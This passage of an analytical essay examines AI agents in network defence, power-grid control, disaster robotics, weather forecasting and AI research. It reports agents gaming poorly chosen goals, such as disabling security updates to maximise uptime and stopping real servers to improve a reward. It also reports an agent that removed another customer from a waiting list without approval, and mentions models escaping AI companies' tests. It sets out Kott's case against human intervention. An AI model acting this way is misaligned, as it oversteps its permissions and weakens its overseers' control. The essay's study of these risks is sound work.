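Kott acknowledges that the agent might "break" a friendly computer, disable important software or delete important data. Developers can reduce this risk but not remove it. He argues that users should weigh the remaining risk against the losses if the agent does not act, which in a war could mean death or destruction. He concedes that this answer is not entirely comforting.

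Whether an agent should delete a suspect program depends heavily on how often its alarms are real. Suppose that real malware would do 100 units of damage, and that deleting a suspect program has a 20% chance of breaking something and doing 10 units of damage. Deletion then does 2 units of damage on average, so it is worthwhile only if more than 2% of alarms are real. If one alarm in 20 is real, deletion prevents 5 units of damage on average, but if one in 200 is real, it prevents only half a unit and does more harm than good. Kott and colleagues note that software that looks for unusual behaviour tends to raise many false alarms.

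Kott thinks that having a person watch the agent and step in as a safeguard would probably make things worse. He compares this person to a passenger in a self-driving car who grabs the wheel when a pedestrian appears. The passenger has driven less since buying the car and is probably less alert than its software. He thinks human intervention is even harder to justify in network defence, where events are too fast and numerous for people to follow. He would rather have people choose the agent's goals and training examples beforehand, test it, and adjust its goals later without rushing.

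Kott is right about decisions that take a second or less, and even the minute that the Patriot crews had was too short. But his comparison also relies on the passenger being out of practice, an effect of automation that Bainbridge warned about. By that reasoning, every task people hand over strengthens the case for leaving the agent alone. Some decisions can also wait. An agent may have to cut a connection at once, but a person could often decide an hour later whether to wipe the disk. Adjusting the agent's goals also requires a working link to it, which the vehicle in the scenario lacks.

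### Disconnecting a server that a hospital needs

Kott and colleagues say a typical goal for a defensive agent is to minimise the number of machines that malware has compromised. The actions they list include disconnecting a computer from the network. An agent with this goal and the ability to take this action could do a lot of harm in a hospital.

Suppose malware infects the server that holds a hospital's prescriptions. The agent can leave the server connected, disconnect it, or block all its connections except those to the ward computers. The table gives invented averages for each action. Some hours of service are lost even if the server stays connected, because the malware may crash it. A lower score is better.

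| Action | Infected machines | Hours without prescriptions | Score counting machines only | Score adding 5 points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave connected | 13 | 6 | 13 | 43 |
| Disconnect | 1 | 6 | 1 | 31 |
| Block all but the wards | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

An agent that counts only infected machines disconnects the server. It has done exactly what its owners asked and has an excellent record, but for six hours nurses can't look up which drugs their patients are due. If the agent is also penalised five points for each hour without access to prescriptions, it blocks only some of the connections. It would choose this option as long as each of those hours counted for more than 0.4 of an infected machine.

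The second objective still allows the agent to disconnect the server when the danger is great enough. If faster malware would infect 100 machines with the server connected and 40 with the partial block, the scores become 130 and 45. Disconnecting is then the best choice because its score, 31, is the lowest.

The right penalty is harder to set for a weapon. The infected computer might control a vehicle's defence against incoming rockets. Disconnecting it for an hour in a depot would do almost no harm, but disconnecting it for a minute under fire could kill the crew. Kott and colleagues consider data about the mission essential for interpreting an agent's other measurements, and an agent that is out of contact may have outdated mission data. The hospital has a similar problem if its inventory still lists the prescription server as a spare, much as American records still listed the school in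 Minab as a military building. An attacker could also trick the agent into disconnecting the server by putting easily detected malware on it.

The workshop report contains a small example of a goal that leaves out the service. It sketches a demonstration agent that runs decoy servers to lure attackers. The agent's reward adds up three ratios, each multiplied by a weight:

- attacks on decoys, divided by attacks on real servers;
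- computing resources freed, divided by total resources;
- justified calls for help, divided by false ones.

In one version, the agent can also stop real servers. Stopping one frees resources and prevents attacks on it, so the first two ratios can both improve while users lose a service. The formula, which is only a teaching example, does not measure that loss.

Running many copies of an agent adds the risk of common-cause failure. Kott and colleagues imagine network gateways that each learn to slow down when traffic from one source suddenly increases. In an emergency, the gateways might all slow down at once, when people need the network most. Kott and colleagues suggest giving the gateways different decision rules.

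### DARPA's two contests

DARPA publicly tested some of the skills these agents need in the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, where seven machines competed without human help. They searched for flaws in programs written for the contest, patched their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies. Scores depended partly on whether patched programs still worked, so a machine could not win by shutting everything down. The winner, Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, earned $2 million and then finished last against human teams at the DEF CON hacking contest.

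The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, required autonomous systems to find and fix flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software. Teams could use large language models. A systematic analysis, *SoK* (2026), calls it the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems of this kind.

In the 2024 semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), teams found 22 of 59 planted software flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). Cybersecurity Dive reports that 42 teams took part and seven advanced to the August 2025 final, which covered 54 million lines of code. The finalists found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave the total as 70, which means the finalists found 77% and patched 61%. ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the contest, later gave a total of 63 in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure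 America’s health care*, which raises those rates to 86% and 68%. On either count, the share of flaws patched more than doubled from about 25% in the semifinal.

Patches took 45 minutes on average. The widely quoted cost of about $152 is per successful task, and tasks included proving that a flaw existed as well as fixing one. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws patched. That figure overstates the cost of a single patch because several teams worked on the same flaws, but it is still well within the range of rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws, which DARPA puts at hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

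The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 flaws in Java programs but none of the six in C, a language common in operating systems and industrial equipment. Some of the tools are still in use. One, called FuzzingBrain, has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, according to daily.dev's summary of a post by the Open Source Security Foundation.

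These results are good evidence that software can find and fix flaws cheaply, but much weaker evidence that an agent can safely defend a running network. A bad patch lost a team points in the contest, but on a hospital server it could stop the wards from working.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

Ordinary security tools already quarantine suspected malware automatically, but Britain plans to go considerably further. In July 2026 its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, described "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against them. Computer Weekly reports that these agents would not necessarily need human intervention. They are part of Cyber Shield, a programme meant to cover government networks and critical national infrastructure. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) still describes the programme as an effort to build such defences.

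Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that agentic defence was not ready for organisations to rely on. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his reasons. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and a failed attempt may do the attacker little harm. Defenders often get no such signal, and they act on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the outage they were trying to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person must judge each action and be accountable for it, which is nearly the opposite of Kott's view.

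They disagree partly because they have different settings in mind. Kott's vehicle is out of contact and may be under attack, but most companies can telephone an engineer. Chismon advises starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and judging any further automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. These criteria work well on the hospital example. Staff can reverse a disconnection in minutes, but the server is critical and every ward uses it, so an agent should probably not disconnect it without a person's approval. Deleting the prescriptions would be worse, because nobody could undo it without a backup.

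### Attacks at machine speed

Organisations may feel unable to wait until agents are ready. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining cheap AI models with software originally made for testing defences. These tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. The NCSC warned that they could take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

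A week later, the agency reported that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network the AI Security Institute had built to test hacking skills, which had no planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. A committee that approves changes once a week cannot work that fast, so it is tempting to let an agent approve them. But patching within hours leaves less time to catch a faulty update like CrowdStrike's.

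According to a commentary published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, human experts cannot simply substitute for the new tools, and organisations will come to need access to these tools to defend themselves adequately. In the short term, according to the commentary, many will use tools from the leading AI companies. If this is right, they will depend on those companies much as the Pentagon depended on Anthropic, and some will have no fallback that is fast enough.

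The NCSC's own evidence makes handing defence to agents less urgent than it sounds. Attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and the agency said good ordinary practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attackers' tools were also noisy and easy to detect, though later ones may not be. The summer's escapes from AI companies' tests included the Hugging Face break-in, and in most of them the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. An organisation that deletes old keys and takes unneeded machines off the internet will have fewer emergencies in which an agent might have to do something drastic. Kott's choice between acting and not acting arises when malware is already on the computer, and ordinary precautions can often keep it out.

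Even ordinary security work, such as patching, is becoming hard to manage by hand. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, says that AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in one month. That is over 30 a day for one piece of software, and every organisation that uses it has to decide which fixes matter and whether they are safe to install. Many will want an agent to sort them. Depending on an agent for this is much less dangerous than depending on one that can disconnect servers, because if the sorting agent fails, the network keeps running and staff are left with a backlog of patches.

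## Learning agents in electricity control rooms

Researchers can test an agent much more safely on a simulated electricity grid than on a live hospital network, and engineers have been building power-flow simulators for decades. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, and its partners have used these simulators since 2019 in the Learning to Run a Power Network contests. The best agents have kept a damaged grid running with switching plans that people would struggle to work out, but they have also let the grid fail in situations that a person could probably have handled.

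### How the contests work

A power line overheats if it carries too much current. If it stays overloaded too long, it disconnects automatically. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn until customers lose their supply.

Operators can relieve an overloaded line by paying one power station to produce less and another to produce more, which is called redispatch. This is expensive. Managing congestion cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). Operators can also switch lines on or off, or change which lines connect to each other inside a substation, so that the power takes a different route. Switching costs very little, but a good arrangement is hard to find because there are so many possibilities.

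Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, describe the contest they ran in 2020 for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. An agent controlled a simulated grid for a week at a time, in steps of five minutes:

1. The agent received the complete state of the grid, including the flow on every line, production and consumption at every point, and how long any line had been out.
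2. It could try an action in a simulator to check the immediate effect, but it had no knowledge of future demand, weather or faults.
3. It then did nothing, switched lines, rearranged a substation or changed the output of power stations. There were more than 70,000 possible switching actions.
4. The simulator calculated the new flows.

The agent could not use the same equipment too often and had to wait a few hours before reconnecting a failed line. If any substation could not meet its customers' demand, this counted as a blackout and the run ended.

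An agent scored −100 for a blackout at the start, 0 for matching an agent that never acted, and 80 for finishing the week. It could earn up to 20 more points by cutting operating costs. The final score was the average over 24 weeks that the competitors had not seen.

### The 2020 robustness track

In the robustness track, which was half of the contest, an opponent program disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines about once a day. The Chinese technology company Baidu won with 59.26 points, ahead of Huawei with 46.89 and the State Grid of China with 44.62. The organisers' program, which used hand-written rules, scored about 25.

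No agent earned any of the points for lower costs, so the practical maximum was 80. In nine of the 24 weeks, every agent failed. Marot and colleagues judged two of these weeks nearly impossible with the actions available, but thought that switching alone might have been enough in four of the others.

Baidu's agent used a neural network with a few million parameters, trained partly by an evolutionary method that tries many variants and builds on the best. All the leading teams supplemented learning with other techniques. They narrowed the 70,000 actions to 1,000 or fewer, had their agents check proposed actions in the simulator, and added rules such as doing nothing while no line was near its limit. In the contest's other track, an agent with no machine learning came second, less than two points behind the winner. It only tried 200 promising switching actions in the simulator.

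The opponent cut a very important line at 6 a.m. on a December morning, as demand was rising. Baidu's agent made 20 changes in four hours, combining up to five at a time, and was the only agent to survive the attack. Marot and colleagues called some of these sequences superhuman, because operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. Later that week, the agent failed after an attack that they thought a human could most probably have dealt with. They concluded that it was better suited to assisting an operator than to running the grid. An operator who had watched it survive the morning attack would have had good reason to trust it when it later failed.

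Training against the opponent seems to have helped. In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) tested agents from two contests under both sets of conditions. An agent that had trained without an opponent fell from 58 points to 19 when it faced one, while Baidu's 2020 winner fell only from 71 to 61. The two agents also differed in other ways, so training against the opponent may not explain the whole gap.

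### Later rounds

The organisers of the 2021 round, called "with trust", shifted their focus to agents that assist people. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) explains that they also made the timing of attacks less regular so that agents could not learn to predict the opponent.

An agent based on AlphaZero, a program that had mastered chess by playing against itself, won the 2022 round of the competition. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents the agent as an assistant that suggests several actions in under a second, shows the likely outcome of each, and leaves the choice to the operator. Another round followed in Delft in 2023. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) accepts that learning agents can do well on it. That paper addresses a separate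 problem, which is that operators must be able to audit a recommendation before they rely on it.

### What control rooms use in 2026

Agents like those in the contests still only advise operators. TenneT, which runs high-voltage grids in the Netherlands and Germany, has a tool called GridOptions that suggests several plans for relieving congestion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based tools to support decisions in a control room, and says that people keep full control. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that GridOptions showed even simple switching plans could reduce line congestion by 10–20%, although grid operators still used switching very little.

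Other tools are at an earlier stage. Planners at two European grid operators were testing a switching program in May 2026. A research project that includes RTE and TenneT was still testing its code in February and planned to put the parts together at RTE in April, according to AI4REALNET (2026). In Germany, the research organisation Fraunhofer presented an assistant that helps control-room staff with analysis but does not intervene in the grid, according to VDE (2026).

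Switzerland's national grid operator, Swissgrid, has gone further with a narrower task. It uses an AI tool to manage control energy, the reserve power that corrects imbalances between supply and demand (Swissgrid, 2026). The tool decides what the grid needs and automatically activates the cheapest offers, while operators check on it regularly. Grid operators will probably first stop requiring a person to approve each action in routine work that has a clear measure of success, such as price.

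If TenneT lost GridOptions now, it could go back to redispatch, which works but costs more. Dependence could still grow even if agents only give advice. If an agent's plans let the same lines carry more power, a grid operator may schedule more power over them. Without the agent, staff would then be unable to keep the grid within its limits using the methods they know.

### Conditions unlike the training data

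The other half of the 2020 contest, the adaptability track, varied the share of renewable energy. Agents trained on grids with 10–30% renewables and then faced four new mixes. In every week at 17% or 22%, at least one agent survived. There were seven weeks in which every agent failed, all at 27% or 32%.

Marot and colleagues thought three of the seven were impossible because many lines were overloaded at the start. Other failures at the 32% mix looked avoidable, although it was only just outside the training range. More wind and solar power also makes a grid harder to run, so we cannot tell from these results how much of the trouble came from unfamiliarity.

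Electricity grids change every year as companies build wind farms and close power stations. CISA warns of "model drift", in which an AI system becomes less accurate because the data it receives no longer resemble its training data. An agent that passed its tests when it was installed could later face grid conditions outside the range it was trained on, even if its software has not changed.

*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* notes that learning agents often settle on doing nothing during training, because the normal arrangement of the grid is usually good enough. Such an agent would look reliable on most days but fail to act in a rare emergency.

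### What the score leaves out

A power cut to a village ended a contest run just as a power cut to a city did, so the two counted the same in the score. Agents also could not deliberately cut off a few customers to keep the power on for the rest, which real operators do as a last resort. An agent with an excellent score has therefore learned nothing about choosing between a hospital and a factory when it cannot supply both.

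The average score can also understate the seriousness of blackouts. An agent that finished 23 of 24 weeks and scored zero in the other would get 76.7 points, close to the practical maximum of 80. On a real grid, that failure rate would mean a blackout about every six months, though daily attacks made the contest much harsher than ordinary operation.

Operators also care whether they can follow what an agent is doing. One of the three leading agents sometimes rearranged substations 15 times in a row. Marot and colleagues suggested that operators might prefer the shorter sequences of Baidu's agent, but the score did not reward brevity.

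Language-model agents can exploit a badly chosen goal in the same way. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written jointly by cybersecurity agencies from five countries, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a restart. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an actual incident in which an agent completed its user's task partly by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it.

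### False sensor data

Contest agents received complete and correct readings, so their scores don't measure how well they would handle false ones. Suppose a line is carrying 110% of its limit but a faulty or hacked sensor reports 60%. Agents commonly follow a rule of doing nothing while all lines are well below their limits, and an agent with this rule would leave the overloaded line alone until it disconnected. Checking actions in the simulator may not help, because the simulation starts from the same false reading.

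A person who approves the agent's plans from the same screen would miss the fault too, as Stuxnet's victims did. CISA advises training staff to check AI output against other sensors, such as voltage or temperature readings, and even against their own senses. An operator in a control room can't hear or touch a line 200 kilometres away, so they would need to check a separate meter or call someone at the substation.

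### Operators who lose practice

The most direct evidence that people lose skill after working with AI is still a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which examined the work of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results for procedures done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%).

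That is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational and compared two periods in one country, so the patients may have differed, or detection rates may have been changing for reasons unrelated to AI.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was too small to settle the matter, because its margin of error allows a real fall of roughly five percentage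 points.

In the Polish study, doctors were also still using AI in other procedures when they were tested, whereas those in the Norwegian study had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Polish results are more relevant to a control room whose agent fails suddenly, because its staff would have been relying on the agent until it failed.

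Grid operators could lose more skill than these doctors, because the doctors kept doing colonoscopies. An operator whose agent handles congestion may go months without working out a switching plan, and would then have to produce one in an emergency, as Bainbridge warned.

### What the official guidance asks of operators

CISA and its partners published their guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, in December 2025. It is voluntary, unlike the duties that EU law will impose on some AI in critical infrastructure. Its main requests are practical:

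- Limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision.
- Do not let large language models make safety decisions.
- Try the system on test equipment before connecting it to a working plant.
- Have suppliers specify when the operator can turn AI features off.
- Keep a way to return to manual control or conventional automation, and include AI failures in emergency plans.

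The guidance also tells operators to maintain their staff's manual skills, but it does not explicitly ask them to test the manual fallback. This is a serious omission, because an untested fallback may not work. The website The IT Nerd (2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The figure is not specific to electricity grids, and some of the other organisations could presumably sustain partial manual operations for that long.

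The five-country guidance on language-model agents, published in May 2026, is stricter. It recommends using such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, although it acknowledges that they increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence. It also recommends increasing their independence in stages, keeping a way to restore an earlier version, and having an agent stop and call a person when it is uncertain. Stopping is sensible for most office work, but an agent that stops halfway through a five-step switching plan could leave a grid in a worse state than it was before. A grid agent would need a safe stopping point after every step and an operator ready to take over.

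In October, CISA, the National Security Agency and the US standards agency NIST added ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that go rogue. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). A grid operator following them would have to plan how to stop a misbehaving agent while keeping the electricity on.

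## Robots and forecasts in disaster response

In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Radiation made it dangerous to send people in to inspect the damage and open valves. According to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, DARPA organised its Robotics Challenge in response, hoping to advance disaster robotics. At the final in June 2015, two months after Eshelman and Derrick cited the contest in their warning, the robots were slow, fell often and needed a lot of human help. Disaster services now rely much more on AI weather models, which have no body and take no action.

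### The 2015 final

*Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015) reports that 23 teams had an hour to get a robot through eight tasks on its own battery power. The tasks included driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve and drilling a hole in a wall, according to Asia Research News. Operators controlled the robots by radio, and DARPA degraded the link to simulate disaster conditions.

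DRC-Hubo, from the South Korean university KAIST, won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. *7 Things We Learned After the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Crowe, 2015) mentions that time and the frequent falls among the reasons people found the event underwhelming. DRC-Hubo's designers did not trust it to stay upright on two legs, so they built it to kneel and roll on wheels. Still, the field had improved since the easier trials of 2013. Robohub reports that ten teams scored more than half the available points, up from three.

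The poor radio link was supposed to reward robots that could act alone, but many waited instead. The New York Times' *Korean Robot Makers Walk Off With $2 Million Prize* (2015) describes machines standing motionless for minutes until the connection improved. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), by the team that came second, reports that people had to help the team's robot interpret its sensor data, so it lost time in every blackout.

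### Acting without a radio link

If opening a door takes 20 small movements, and the operator has to wait a minute for a usable connection before each one, the robot spends a third of its hour standing still. A robot that can open the door on a single command waits only once, but nobody checks its movements as it makes them. If each movement has a 2% chance of going badly wrong, there is about a 33% chance that at least one of the 20 will (1 − 0.98²⁰), and the operator may not find out until the link returns. With a good link, the operator could catch some of these mistakes, but the robot would also have less need to act alone. Autonomy is therefore most useful when the link is poor, which is also when people are least able to correct it. Kott's network-defence agent, designed for vehicles out of radio contact, has the same problem.

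A robot that stopped and waited in the contest lost only time, but waiting could be the worst choice in a burning building or a reactor where pressure is rising.

Human control was not especially safe either. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), a paper by one of the finalist teams, notes that operator mistakes caused failures for many teams. In this team's second run, an operator triggered the wrong motion. The robot also got caught on debris, which the crew had never practised for, and its motors overheated. The team wanted software that would guard against dangerous commands and pause the robot when something unexpected happened. Operators may also not know when to step in. An interviewee in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), which covers 16 search-and-rescue missions, said that robots might have entered dangerous places without the operator noticing.

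The second-placed team reports that its current robot can go through doors and sort objects automatically in tens of seconds, with little operator attention. That is a great improvement on 2015, though a door in a laboratory is much easier to get through than one in a wrecked power station.

### AI weather models

A conventional weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves physical equations on a supercomputer to predict what happens next. An AI model starts from a similar estimate but applies patterns learned from decades of past weather. It can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor.

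The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, put its AI model into full operation on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that the AI model's errors are 5–15% lower than those of the centre's physics-based model for most variables.

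The AI model still depends on the physics model. Most AI weather models learn from ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which was made with physics-based software, and they start each forecast from the physics system's analysis of current conditions. ECMWF has continued to develop both models, and upgraded them on the same day in May 2026.

The US weather agency NOAA introduced its own AI models in December 2025. One of its systems combines AI and physics-based forecasts, and in early tests it consistently did better than either kind alone, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. An agency spokesperson told CBS News that the new models were not meant to replace the traditional ones.

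### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center, part of NOAA, first used AI models in real-time forecasting in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' forecasts with the centre's official ones. Google DeepMind's model predicted the tracks of Atlantic storms slightly better than the centre up to three days ahead, and those of eastern Pacific storms better from two to five days ahead. The centre's forecasters could consult DeepMind's model, so the comparison does not show how well they would have done without AI. It does suggest that their adjustments did not always improve on the model's track.

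Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica that October, was the most striking case. According to NOAA, the official forecast four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles. A hurricane specialist quoted by Gizmodo put the main US physics model's average five-day error at over 500 miles. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that DeepMind's model gave forecasters the confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts well in advance. Wallace Hogsett, then the centre's science officer, warned against judging a model by one storm. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), he says traditional models did better in other cases.

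DeepMind's lead has since grown. By early September 2026, its track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones five days ahead, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Much of this record comes from the Pacific, because the Atlantic produced only one hurricane all year (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026).

That hurricane, Isaias, struck Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The European and American physics models put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. The Hurricane Center issues warnings about 36 hours before it expects dangerous winds. If it had relied on a forecast that put landfall 24 hours too late, people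 would have had about 12 hours to leave.

### Record heat and sudden storms

Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AI weather models underestimated record-breaking extremes, especially heat. This fits the expectation that AI models do worst in weather more extreme than anything in their training data, as grid agents did with unfamiliar mixes of renewable energy. But Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that such comparisons with physics models are unfair. Many AI models learn to minimise their squared error, which leads them to predict an average. If a city has an even chance of 30°C or a record 40°C tomorrow, such a model forecasts 35°C. A single run of a physics model gives one possible outcome, so it sometimes forecasts 40°C.

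Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes, using land temperatures from 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's AI ensemble. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, although the AI still did better on measures that also penalise false alarms. This is good evidence that AI models can handle record heat, but it covers one year and provides little evidence about other extremes.

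Hurricane strength is harder for some AI models to predict. Local 10 reports that ECMWF's AI model vastly underestimated it and did worse than a forecast based only on past averages. In August ECMWF added a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but only for its single forecast and not yet for the ensemble that forecasters prefer. Storms that strengthen very quickly are hard for everyone to predict. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts detected more of these storms than the models did in 2023–25, but AI models were in use for only the last of those seasons.

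DeepMind's forecasts are also unstable. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the model had the smallest average track error, but its predicted track shifted erratically while the official forecast moved steadily east. If an official orders an evacuation based on one forecast and cancels it based on the next, fewer people may obey later orders. The Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, which seems sensible for a forecast that people have to act on.

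### Which of these machines are agents

AI weather models are predictors, not goal-driven agents. They produce a forecast, and people decide whether to close a port or evacuate a town. A deployed model has no goal that more money or computing power would help it achieve, so Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals does not apply to it. A predictor can still be adaptive. One of the Hurricane Center's forecasting aids combines several models according to their past performance and corrects their biases. It was the best guide to storm strength in early September 2026.

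A rescue robot that works out how to get through a door is goal-driven in a limited way. So are the drones that have carried defibrillators to people with suspected cardiac arrest in Sweden, flying largely automatically under a pilot's supervision. In Copenhagen, predictive software has analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests, but in a randomised trial its alerts did not significantly improve the dispatchers' recognition of them. Some American dispatch centres use voice agents for non-emergency calls. These are closer to goal-driven agents because they choose what to ask and when to transfer a caller to a person. If one fails, its calls go back to the people who also answer 911.

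### How far the US weather service depends on AI

The National Weather Service lost more than 600 employees in 2025, about 15% of its staff, under the Trump administration's federal workforce cuts. AI did not replace them, but their departure weakened the fallback the service would need if its AI models failed. The four questions about dependence have different answers for DeepMind's model and for the systems it relies on.

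If Google withdrew its model tomorrow, the Hurricane Center would continue forecasting without interruption because the physics models already run every day. Its forecasts would be less accurate, perhaps much less accurate at five days. Forecasters would also notice a decline fairly quickly, since within days they can compare each forecast with what the storm did. Maven's users had no such regular check on whether a building was still a barracks.

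Skill is a greater concern. *National Weather Service in 'transition' as hurricane season begins* (Harvey, 2026) reports that many of those who left were experienced meteorologists or technicians who maintained the radars. By June the service had hired about 274 people but was still more than 300 short of its earlier numbers. *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most of the vacancies were for entry-level jobs. New staff who learn the job with a very good AI model may get little practice at forecasting without it.

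The most widely shared parts of the system are the measurements and the physics-based analysis. If they deteriorate, AI and physics forecasts can go wrong together in a common-cause failure. The staff cuts at NOAA created this risk on a small scale, because some offices launched fewer weather balloons or launched them late. The president-elect of the American Meteorological Society compared the situation to removing bolts from a steel building when nobody knows how many it can spare (quoted in Pillion, 2025, *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs*).

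In April 2026, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City after an afternoon forecast had given no chance of any. Dineen (2026) reports in *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* that missed or delayed balloon launches that morning could have contributed to the error. The weather service denies that its models have got worse overall. Alan Gerard, a retired NOAA meteorologist, found that its global model became less accurate between 2024 and 2025, but nobody has done the detailed study needed to determine whether the disrupted launches were responsible. Gerard (2026) reports in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites* that launches returned to their normal schedule across most of the country on 1 November. Alaska still seems to have gaps.

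NOAA also plans to retire many older models, but their replacements are newer physics models. NOAA's *Legacy Model Retirement* requires each replacement to perform at least as well as the old model before the old one is retired. Two of the hurricane models due to be retired were the best individual models for forecasting the strength of Atlantic storms at most lead times in 2023–25, though their successor generally beat them in 2025. A replacement can match an old model on average and still do worse in an unusual storm, so it would be useful to keep the old one running for a few seasons after the switch.

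Refusing to rely on AI would also carry risks. In October 2026, it would have meant planning for Isaias with models that were a day late. Forecasters can get most of the benefit of AI without becoming dependent on it if they keep running physics models, which improve the combined forecast and serve as a fallback. The main risk to this arrangement is that, after several seasons in which AI does better, shutting down the supercomputers that run the physics models may look like an easy way to save money. Most AI models would then need another source for the analyses they start from.

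## AI agents in research laboratories

A company that uses AI agents to develop AI may not discover a mistake until after the agents have helped build the next model, whereas weather forecasters find out within days whether an AI forecast was right. Anthropic is probably the best-documented example of such a company. Its model Claude, which the Pentagon spent about seven months removing from its systems, now does a large share of the work on later versions of Claude.

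### How much of the work Claude does

Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its code base in September 2026. The figure comes from the company's filing for its stock-market listing, as summarised by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Earlier in the year the share was 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The filing also states that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

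These figures show how hard the code has become to check. If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, the equivalent is now 4,500, and reading them all in an eight-hour day would mean reading more than nine lines a minute. Engineers probably leave much of the checking to automated tests and other AI models. The figures measure only the amount of code, so they are little evidence of who decides what to build.

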